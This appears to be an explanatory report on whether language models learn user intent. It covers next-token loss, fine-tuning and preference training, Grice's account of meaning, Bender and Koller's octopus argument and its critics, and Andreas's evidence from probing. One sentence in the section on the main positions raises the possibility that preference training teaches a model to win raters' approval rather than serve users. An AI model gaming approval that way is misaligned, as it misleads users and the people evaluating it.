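# Whether language models learn user intent from next-token prediction, and what preference training changes

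## Next-token prediction, user intent and understanding

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. To build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, companies first train a network to predict text, most of it from the web, and then train it further on example answers and on people's judgements of answers. Researchers disagree about when in this process, if ever, a model comes to understand what a user wants.

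If someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a model trained only on next-token prediction, the model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Spain?" An assistant built from the same model replies "Paris". The list of questions doesn't help the person who asked, but it is a reasonable continuation because training text contains such lists, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. The first model may not have recognized the question as a request, or it may have recognized the request but not been trained to answer it.

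The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the same model may well continue with "Paris" if the prompt reads "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". It therefore produced the list for some reason other than ignorance of the fact. The new wording does not show whether the model had registered a request the first time, because the output would be the same whether "Answer:" gives the model information it had missed or only makes an answer the most likely next text.

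Recorded failures leave the same doubt. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint two from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote "The small dog crossed the road." They comment that the model ignores the intent of the request. This describes the output well but leaves open what happened inside the model. Newer models fail this way less often. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, developers now get more flexible behaviour out of the first phase of training by choosing its data better. But the failure still occurs. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, shows a small recent model from the French company Mistral treating an instruction as text to complete.

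### What the training loss rewards

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given a context, a model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an illustration from the 2026 edition of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

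Next-token prediction adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a real text. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability, as course slides from Vassar College (2025) define it, and training averages it over all the tokens in the data:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

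Here w_t is the true token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. If a model gives probability 0.5 to one true token and 0.1 to the next, the losses are 0.693 and 2.303, and the average is about 1.50.

This formula has no term for the user. Suppose that seven in ten training documents containing the France question continue with another question and three in ten continue with "Paris", and count each continuation as a single token. A model gets the lowest average loss, about 0.61, by matching those frequencies, with a probability of 0.7 on another question and 0.3 on "Paris". A model that put 0.99 on "Paris" and 0.01 on another question would have an average loss of about 3.23 on the same documents. Next-token training therefore penalises a model for behaving like an assistant wherever the training text continues differently.

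Some critics go further and argue that a system which only predicts tokens cannot understand anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it does not follow that a piano cannot produce harmony. Likewise, "it predicts the next token" describes what training rewards but does not specify what a network computes to predict well. Predicting the line after the France question depends on whether the document is a quiz, a homework sheet or a message to a friend, so a network that could tell these apart would have a lower loss than one that could not. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a low loss alone that the network infers what the writer wants. Whether telling the documents apart amounts to that is an empirical question.

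### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has had only next-token training on a large body of text, the phase that developers call pretraining. Everything afterwards is post-training, and it usually runs in this order:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue next-token training on example requests paired with good responses.
- In preference training, people or other models judge which of two or more responses to a request is better, and developers use the judgements to make the favoured kind of response more probable.
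- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many developers now add, a program checks answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, and training rewards the correct ones.

One form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses raters prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on raters' choices between pairs of responses.

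SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but different documents. In the fine-tuning examples an answer follows every question, so the loss is now lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1, rather than 0.3. A model could make that adjustment just by learning which kind of document it is now in, without learning anything new about France or about people who ask questions. It could also, in principle, learn from the examples what a request is. Either would explain why the model now answers "Paris" instead of producing a list of questions.

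An early comparison in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of how much a prompt alone can do. The team built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3 by SFT followed by RLHF. Two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for a prefix to users' requests that would get GPT-3 itself to follow instructions, and the team used the best one they found. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix about 71% of the time. So some of GPT-3's apparent failure to follow requests came from how people had presented them. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because raters judged overall quality, including accuracy and tone, and a model can do worse on those even when it correctly identifies what the user asked for.

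### Three senses of "user intent"

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act on the user's intentions, including both explicit ones, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of following the intentions of operators, "stated and unstated". Both descriptions cover several things, and a model might get some right and others wrong.

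Suppose a tenant pastes an email into an assistant and writes, "Can you check the grammar in this email to my landlord? I don't want to sound angry." The requested task, what the tenant explicitly asks for, is a grammar check. The communicative intention, what the tenant means the reader to recognise, also includes softening the tone, since the second sentence would otherwise have no point. The underlying goal, what the tenant is trying to achieve, may not appear in the message at all. For example, the tenant might hope to renew a lease that runs out in spring.

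If an assistant corrects two commas in the tenant's message but leaves the insults in, it has done the requested task but missed the communicative intention. If it softens the wording but keeps a threat to withhold the rent, it may satisfy both the request and the intention and still damage the tenant's goal. Serving the goal can even mean departing from the request, for instance by advising the tenant to wait a day before sending anything. That is riskier because the assistant has to guess the goal and may guess wrong.

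The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of communicative intention in his 1957 article *Meaning*. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends to produce some response in a hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding. Grice used examples to argue for the last two conditions. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner intends to produce a belief but has not told the detective anything, and the plan depends on the detective not recognising the intention. A photograph of a man's wife in another man's arms would convince the husband whatever he thought of the motive for showing it, but a drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he took the artist to be telling him something.

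The tenant's remark about sounding angry works like the drawing: it leads the reader to change the tone only if the reader sees why the tenant made it. Hearers recover much ordinary meaning this way, including implicatures, the things a speaker conveys without literally saying them. The tenant's hope of renewing the lease falls outside Grice's account because the tenant does not intend the assistant to recognise it, though a helpful reader might still infer it.

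On Grice's account, "What is the capital of France?" expresses different communicative intentions in a quiz book and in a chat window, though it appears to ask for the same thing in both. A quiz writer already knows the answer and means to test the reader. A base model that continues the list of questions may thus be closely following the intention of the kind of writer whose text the prompt most resembles, but it is wrong about who is writing and why.

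Post-training does not give a model direct access to the user's intention either. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, mostly for requests that other people had sent in. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to do their best to infer what each user wanted and to skip very unclear requests, and acknowledged that a user's actual intention might differ from the contractor's interpretation. The gap is probably smallest for the requested task, which the prompt states. Users intend readers to recognize their communicative intention, but they may have relied on context that the contractor lacked. If a user never mentioned an underlying goal, the contractor could only guess at it, and the training data recorded that guess.

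### Three senses of "understanding" an intent

Saying that a model understands an intent can mean that it represents the intent, acts on it, or has states or words that are about it. Experiments usually test a thin sense of representation, in which some internal state varies with what the user wants and can affect later processing. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. A model acts on an intent if its responses reliably fit that intent, even when the wording and setting change. Aboutness is more demanding, because a state or sentence about the user's intent must refer to that intent, and can therefore be right or wrong about it.

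A language model could represent what a user wants without acting on it, or do what the user wants without representing it. For example, a base model could have an internal state that distinguishes requests for translation from requests for summaries and still continue "The small dog" with "crossed the road", because its training favoured that continuation. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated the second case in 1981 by imagining a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that stores a good reply to every question a judge might ask. Blockhead would give people what they asked for without working out what they wanted, because it only looks up the input and prints the stored reply. The comparison is partly apt for language models, which can memorise a great deal of their training text. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that models work like Blockhead as the hypothesis to refute, and argue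 that it fails because models can also blend learned patterns into new outputs. They think behaviour alone cannot settle the question, so researchers also have to examine the internal processing.

A state can also track an intent without being about it. Imagine a network that learns to predict a shop's log of numerical codes, where one series comes from customers who want refunds and another from customers who want exchanges. A state inside the network might separate the two groups perfectly. Many philosophers would still say that the state concerns only which code comes next, since the network has never had any contact with customers, money or goods. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about everything a model learns from text alone in their octopus argument of 2020. Conversely, words can be about an intent that no internal state tracks. A company's automatic reply may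 open with "We understand that you would like a refund" whatever the customer wrote. That sentence is about the customer's wishes, and is sometimes false, although nothing in the mail system tracks what any customer wants.

In everyday cases, doing what someone wants can occur without having states about what they want, and vice versa. A vending machine reliably gives buyers what they want, but hardly anyone would say it has states about their wants. A tourist who is asked for directions can understand the question completely and still be unable to help.

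These distinctions make some statements seem less contradictory. Barolo writes that language models have not understood a single word of their training text "in the way we understand this sentence", and a few pages later describes SFT as teaching models to recognise instructions. Both can be true, because the first remark compares a model's relation to language with a human reader's, and the second concerns what a model does with a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin credit next-token prediction with giving models knowledge of concepts and of the world, but deny in passing that language models have intentionality, the property of being about something. Someone could accept both claims by treating that knowledge as representation in the thin sense, though a critic could reply that a state which is not about anything should not be called knowledge.

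### The main positions

People hold four views on whether language models learn user intent, sometimes in combination. The first is that a base model learns patterns among words and nothing about what writers want, and that post-training adds further patterns linking requests to replies. The second is that a network cannot predict human text well without inferring what writers want, so post-training mostly makes use of an ability the model already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly suggested that feedback "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The third is that a model learns to identify what a user wants, or gets much better at it, when training rewards responses that satisfy people and penalises those that do not. The fourth is that preference training rewards winning raters' approval, and a model may learn to do that instead of learning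 what the user wants.

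## The argument that intent cannot be learned from text alone

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that a base model learns nothing about what writers want. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had been arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand language. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, proposed writing an academic paper to end the dispute, but Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it did not.

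### The premises

Bender and Koller call any observable realisation of language a form, whether marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intentions:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intentions, and M contains each pair (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intention i. Understanding an expression means retrieving i given e. An intention can be to inform someone, to ask for something or just to socialise, and it concerns something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!", a bank account or an imaginary world.

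Listeners work out a speaker's intent (i) from an expression (e) in two steps. They first identify the expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across all its uses, and then combine it with what they know about the situation and the speaker's state of mind. For example, a photographer who asks someone "to do a Napoleon" wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat, which the listener can't work out just from knowing that Napoleon was a French emperor.

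The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and communicative intentions, which concern things outside language.
2. A system trained only on string prediction sees only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to learn which intentions they express.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on string prediction has no way to learn meaning.

The conclusion does not follow without the third line, which people who retell the argument often leave out. A doctor who sees only blood counts can still learn that a patient has an infection, because infections change blood counts in regular ways. Similarly, a model that sees only forms could learn intentions if intentions affected those forms clearly enough.

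Bender and Koller's conclusion applies only to language models, which they define as "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". This includes a base model trained on text, but excludes models also trained on photographs, on people's judgements of their answers, or on whether their code ran correctly. Supervised fine-tuning is a borderline case. It is still string prediction, but on chosen pairs of requests and responses, and Bender and Koller accept that datasets which label how one text relates to another contain more than form. They write that a system trained with such additions could learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data".

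The argument therefore does not apply to today's chat assistants. They may still not understand anyone, but the argument cannot show this. Whether human feedback supplies what text lacks is a separate question. The blog essay *Polly wants a better argument* complains, with some justification, that people use the argument to dismiss all large language models anyway.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices which words appear in similar contexts. This part of the story corresponds to pretraining.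 The octopus is so intelligent, and can listen for so long, that its later failures cannot be blamed on a lack of intelligence or data.

The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A's messages as if it were B. It handles small talk well. Bender and Koller think that small talk serves a mainly social purpose and only has to be coherent, so fluent chat is poor evidence of understanding.

A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build and test the catapult. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied with this answer. The example is meant to show that a conversation can seem to succeed because the human reader supplies all the meaning.

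Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. A stock phrase would not help A this time. Bender and Koller say that a useful answer requires mapping words accurately to real things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking, and that the octopus would fail. They add that A would discover the deception if A survived the bear.

They tried the emergency on GPT-2, a base model OpenAI released in 2019. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" When they reworded the prompt so that a survivalist was about to give advice, one of its continuations recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

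The bear scene tests several things at once. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard objects that it tests experience rather than understanding of language, since many fluent English speakers don't know how to design a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller's paper also describes two narrower cases that avoid this problem. In one, a system trains on the text of Java programs without seeing them run, and must then execute a program. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but chose them because the training data so clearly lack what the tests require.

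Supporters of this argument also cite the way children learn. In an experiment by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl, infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is weak support for a claim about meaning, because speech sounds are form. The infants failed to learn even form from passive exposure, whereas language models do learn form that way, so what an infant needs to learn may be a poor guide to what a network needs.

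### What the "stochastic parrots" paper added

In 2021 Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about the costs and risks of ever larger language models. One passage, reproduced in the blog post *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent*, says that people who talk to each other share common ground, know that they share it, and use language to convey their intentions. Text from a language model, by contrast, "is not grounded in communicative intent". The model is called a parrot because it stitches together sequences of forms from its training data, and stochastic because it does so according to probabilities. The passage also warns, as quoted in *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, that fluent output is risky because people readily assume that strings in their own language express somebody's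 intention.

This claim is about a model's own intentions, whereas the octopus argument is mainly about whether a model can grasp other people's. A machine in a mail room could sort letters correctly by what the writers want without intending to communicate anything. So a language model might still identify what a user is asking for even if no language model means anything by its output.

Some readers also doubt that text without an intention behind it must lack meaning. The essay *Mapping latent spaces*, in the journal Startwords, points out that historians routinely find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and ruins that never had a single author with a clear purpose. Some defenders of the parrot label also have reasons other than the original ones. *In defense of stochastic parrots* accepts the label on the grounds that the servers contain no conscious creature, but the definition of meaning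 in the octopus paper does not mention consciousness. Bender (2024) was more cautious in a talk to information architects, saying that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative intent" and that some language systems have none.

### Whether meaning requires reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the relations a concept has to other concepts. They accuse Bender and Koller of wrongly assuming that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to.

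The main example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see or stamps larger than a house. Nobody who knows the term has considered all of these objects, so knowing it cannot mean having matched it to each one. People know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Other terms, such as "justice", have no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one.

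On this view, a network that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery already has part of the meaning of "stamp". Researchers must examine how the network's internal states relate to one another to find out how much of the meaning it has, because the training data and objective are not enough to determine this. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text represented colour terms with many of the same relations that hold among the colours people see.

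Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that a system could learn elaborate structure from form, including which words are similar, but refuse to call this meaning because people use language to convey intentions about something outside language. The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning", but it also matters in practice because different requests require different parts of what the two camps call meaning. To soften a tenant's email to a landlord, for example, an assistant has to know how insults, politeness and anger are related, but it does not have to be able to recognize the landlord.

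Piantadosi and Hill accept that conceptual role does not give current models everything. They agree that the octopus lacks parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They also list "knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words" among the things that even models trained on images lack, which is close to what Bender and Koller say is missing. The stamp example makes it plausible that a text-trained model can have the concept of a request or a complaint, but it gives less reason to think that the model can tell what a particular person wants.

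Piantadosi and Hill also answer the charge that language models are parrots by separating two senses of intention. In the semantic sense, a model's sentence has an intention behind it if it comes from an internal representation of what the sentence expresses. They think language models meet this condition because they convert internal states into language. In the pragmatic sense, a speaker plans to achieve something by speaking. Piantadosi and Hill think models probably do some implicit planning too, but the studies they cite examine belief-like states and the tracking of situations in a text, not planning.

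### Whether text can fix what words refer to

In a reply to the octopus argument, Søgaard agrees with Piantadosi and Hill that the argument applies at most to referential meaning, the link between words and things, and not to inferential meaning, the way words and sentences bear on one another. The octopus might learn that coconuts have hard shells and grow on palm trees, and be able to draw conclusions from this, without ever being able to recognise a coconut.

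Søgaard goes further and argues that text can probably fix reference as well. The example is a radio that contains a language model and a one-pixel camera. From years of talk shows, the model learns that people use "violet" and "purple" in very similar contexts and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones. Its map of colour words gradually takes on the shape of human colour perception. If the camera's map of colours has the same shape, aligning the two maps shows which word goes with which colour, without any examples of words paired with colours. The method fails only if the map is so symmetrical that it fits in more than one way.

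To test the idea, Søgaard compared BERT-Large, a model trained on text, with ResNet152, a model trained to classify images. Søgaard used a small number of matched images and words to calculate a linear mapping from the image model's representations to the language model's, then applied it to concepts not used in the calculation. For 68% of these concepts, the right word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059 candidates, compared with about 0.13% expected from guessing. Larger language models gave better matches.

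This is good evidence that text and images lead networks to similar structures. But the matched pairs link words to things, which is what the octopus lacks, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could learn those links from text alone. Søgaard supports that stronger claim by analogy with translation systems, which can align the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. Even a perfect match between words and pictures wouldn't be enough for meaning as Bender and Koller define it, because someone who can identify every coconut on the beach may still not know whether a friend who says "That's a heavy coconut" wants help carrying it.

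According to *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), the philosopher Steffen Koch applies the causal theory of reference to language models. On this theory, a name refers to something because a chain of uses leads back to it. A model that outputs "Paris" would refer to Paris because it got the name from people who used it to refer to Paris. The reply calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Even if the strategy works, the model could refer to Paris without being any better at recognising what a user means.

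### Whether text is only form

Another objection concerns the second and third premises together. People's aims affect what they write, so their writing is indirect evidence of their aims. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They also cite a result by Packard and colleagues showing that the shape of a dynamical system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a series of measurements along just one. They suggest that text is a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts.

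Bender and Koller also describe the islanders' messages as "a projection of their communicative intents" into linguistic forms, and say that the octopus learns a reflection of those intents. They argue that it could not work backwards from the projection, because it cannot form and test hypotheses about what the islanders intend.

A small calculation shows what each side has right. Suppose that A writes on some nights for company and on others to get a weather reading from B's island. Let i be the reason for writing and e the whole message. The octopus can observe how often each message occurs:

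$$P(e) = \sum_i P(i)\,P(e \mid i)$$

The octopus sees only the left side of the formula. But if weather nights bring short questions and many numbers, an octopus that keeps track of two kinds of night will predict the rest of a message better from its opening. In doing so, it may acquire an internal state that varies with A's intention, which is representation in the thin sense. But the formula gives the same frequencies whether the two values of i are "company" and "weather" or 1 and 2, so the octopus can't learn from the frequencies of these messages alone that one kind of night has to do with rain. Søgaard would reply that a much larger body of text relates rain to so many other things that only one interpretation fits.

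Web text also contains more direct records of what people wanted. Bender and Koller discuss the unit tests that programmers publish, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, and the "tl;dr" that internet users write before a summary. They concede that a system could learn something about meaning from such material, but say that a human developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests.

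That restriction is hard to defend. A network trained on next-token prediction has to predict the expected outputs wherever they appear in its training text, and its loss falls if it can work them out from the code, whether or not they are labeled as part of a test. The same is true of answers that follow questions and results that follow instructions. If such passages count as more than form, the second premise is false of base models trained on the web, because their training text includes these passages. If they count as form, then form carries more information about meaning than the third premise allows.

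Bender and Koller could answer that all of this is still text, which doesn't contain the physical things it refers to, such as coconuts. That answer is much weaker for tasks whose results are themselves text, such as translating a sentence, correcting grammar or summarising a report, because the training data can contain both the request and the thing requested. These tasks make up a large share of what people ask of assistants.

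Defenders of the argument have a better reply, which is that some of the context needed to interpret language never gets into the text. *To Dissect an Octopus* reconstructs their reasoning as the claim that people use a great deal of knowledge from outside language to work out what words mean on a given occasion and what the speaker intends. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) gives an example from earlier work with the linguist Alex Lascarides. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a companion if it is raining. The companion says yes, but when the person concludes that they should take the umbrella, the companion objects, "I didn't say that." Saying "yes" commits the companion to the claim that it is raining, but whether it was also meant as advice depends on context that a transcript may not record.

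Yet people who read old letters or a stranger's email also lack much of this context. In the same lecture, Bender notes that readers usually cannot check their interpretation with the writer, but still "project a model of mind". They often succeed because they draw on a lifetime of their own experience. Jacob Andreas proposes that language models infer the authors behind texts, which raises the question of whether reading on a vast scale can partly replace that experience.

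### The octopus and current models

Bender and Koller say that a system trained on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". No experiment could refute an a priori claim, but they also predicted that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. They argued that, without learning meaning, the system would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses to keep replying sensibly, because people keep having new things to say.

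Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That prediction failed, because GPT-3, which OpenAI released a month before their octopus paper appeared, could do sums of this size after training only on string prediction.

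The prediction that the octopus would fail in an emergency has not held up well either. By 2023 Søgaard had obtained decent advice on coconut catapults and bear attacks from language models, and *Polly wants a better argument* maintains that the prediction is false even for models trained only on text. Bender and Koller said that the amount of form was irrelevant, so they cannot defend the prediction by pointing out that the octopus heard only two islanders while a language model has read many pages about bears and weapons.

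Newer systems also do things that stored replies cannot explain. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that in early 2026 four physicists worked with OpenAI's models on an unsolved problem in theoretical physics. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it correct after running for 12 hours. No training text could have contained the solution, since nobody had found it. However, these models have had extensive post-training, so the result does not show what string prediction achieves by itself.

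If text-only models can usefully advise A about the bear, three claims cannot all be true: that giving such advice requires grasping meaning, that form alone cannot teach meaning, and that these models learned from form alone. In 2020, Bender and Koller wrote that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. One could likewise say that useful advice about the bear does not require understanding, which would preserve the a priori claim that form alone cannot teach meaning. But that claim would then no longer predict that a model will respond badly to what people ask. According to Søgaard, Koller had already qualified the Turing test prediction by 2021.

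Bender was still defending the argument in March 2025, in a debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that is summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bender said that language models learn only from the form of words and that chatbots make sense to us because we do the sense-making. On this view, giving a system text and getting text back may look like a test of reasoning, but it tests how closely the system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but thought that people could judge it by questioning a system in depth. Bender's objection also creates a problem for the octopus story. If textual replies are no evidence of whether a system understands, a bad reply about the bear would be no better as evidence than a good one.

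In the February 2026 lecture, Bender presented the octopus argument essentially unchanged. She argued that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. One slide gives "GPT-3 et al" as the language models whose only input is form. This is a fair description of GPT-3 and other base models trained on text, but not of the chatbots that the lecture later criticises, because their developers have also trained them on people's judgements, and often on images.

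## The argument that predicting text requires inferring intent

A reviewer who wants to warn people off a kettle will show that aim in nearly every sentence, so a system predicting the review word by word will do better if it infers early on that the reviewer is unhappy. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses observations like this to argue that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent what writers want. Andreas accepts Bender and Koller's point that training text contains no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind, but thinks that indirect evidence can reveal a lot about it.

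The argument has four steps:

1. People write documents to achieve goals, in the light of what they believe.
2. Their goals and beliefs affect which words they choose. The early words of a document are therefore evidence about the writer, and the later words depend on the same goals and beliefs.
3. A predictor that infers the goals and beliefs from the early words will predict the later words better than one that does not.
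4. Training pushes a network towards better prediction, so the network may come to represent writers' goals and beliefs even though nobody has labelled them.

Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so general knowledge about vegetables doesn't help much. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to infer what else someone who believes it would think.

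Andreas borrows a standard account of action from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a person's beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions, and an intention to communicate leads them to say or write something. In this report's terms, the desire is the underlying goal and the intention to communicate is the communicative intention. Andreas admits that this is a simplification, since the web also includes text that programs generated or that people wrote with no particular message in mind.

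Andreas concludes only that models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. This is weaker than the claim that prediction requires inferring intent. On this account, a base model also has no intent of its own. It has learned from millions of people who contradict each other, so any belief or goal it represents belongs to the particular writer whose text it is continuing.

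### A sum over possible writers

The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let c be the context, w the next token, and z the situation that the text comes from, such as a type of writer or document. Then

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\,P(w \mid z, c)$$

The probability of the next token is an average over possible situations, each weighted by how probable it is given the text so far.

Suppose that "What is the capital of France?" comes from a quiz list with probability 0.6 and from a Q&A page with probability 0.4. An answer follows the question with probability 0.1 in quiz lists and 0.9 on Q&A pages. The probability that an answer comes next is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

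Now suppose someone adds a heading above the question, and this heading is 25 times as likely on an answer page as in a quiz list. The odds of an answer page rise from 0.4 : 0.6 to 10 : 0.6, a probability of about 0.943. The probability of an answer becomes 0.943 × 0.9 + 0.057 × 0.1, or about 0.85. The heading raised this probability only by making an answer page more likely. It gave the model no information about France and didn't change its weights. This may be why a base model that continues the bare question with more questions will output "Paris" when the prompt includes "Answer:".

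The same formula appears in an influential explanation of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although OpenAI had not trained it to learn from examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that predicting long documents teaches a model to infer a hidden "concept" that a document's sentences share, such as the usual layout of a biography, and that the model likewise infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt.

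One difficulty is that such prompts do not look like training documents, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway if each example provides more evidence about the concept than these unnatural jumps obscure. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* changes by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)} = e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$$

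where r_n is the average log ratio per example. If r_n settles at a negative value, the wrong concept loses weight exponentially. When each example is twice as likely under the right concept, for instance, ten examples reduce the relative weight of the wrong one by a factor of 1,024.

The proof assumes that a simple random process generates the documents and that the model has learned this process perfectly. To see whether real networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues trained small ones on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Networks did not learn this way when the training text contained only one concept, or when it contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens in random order, so the ability depended on the training text having a concept to infer.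 The networks also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from the training text, so they could recognise a familiar task but not learn a new one.

Large language models fit the theory less neatly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that their in-context predictions violate a condition that Bayesian reasoning must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, a Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction as more data arrive. But *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later experiments in which networks did approximate Bayesian predictions, even for kinds of functions absent from their training. It seems safest to treat the formula as an approximate description of what models do. The hidden variable in these experiments was also closer to a requested task than to a communicative intention or an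 underlying goal. For example, a model can infer that a prompt calls for Marie Curie's nationality without inferring why someone wants to know it.

### The evidence that Andreas gathered

Andreas began with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels.

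When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with an author who believed A, 33% with one who believed B, and the rest mixed the two. A probe on its internal state at the fifth statement identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, nobody could do much better, because an author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16. Starting the network in the average state for A articles made it write like an A author 89% of the time. But a running record of which sets had come up so far could produce all of these results. Such a record varies with the author's beliefs and controls the output, so it is a representation in the thin sense, but people usually mean much more than that by knowing someone's mind.

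The best-known example from real text is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2017. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. One of its 4,096 units indicated whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. When the researchers fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly. Expressing approval or disapproval is a large part of what reviewers intend, so this example is closer to inferring intent than the encyclopedia example is.

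In a third study, Belinda Li and colleagues probed two text-trained models, BART and T5, for the states of objects in adventure games and laboratory instructions. The probes were up to 97% accurate, even for facts that the text implied but did not state. After the researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. Andreas presents this as evidence that models represent beliefs. The study is less relevant to intent, because a model could represent whether a beaker is full without representing what anyone wants to do with it.

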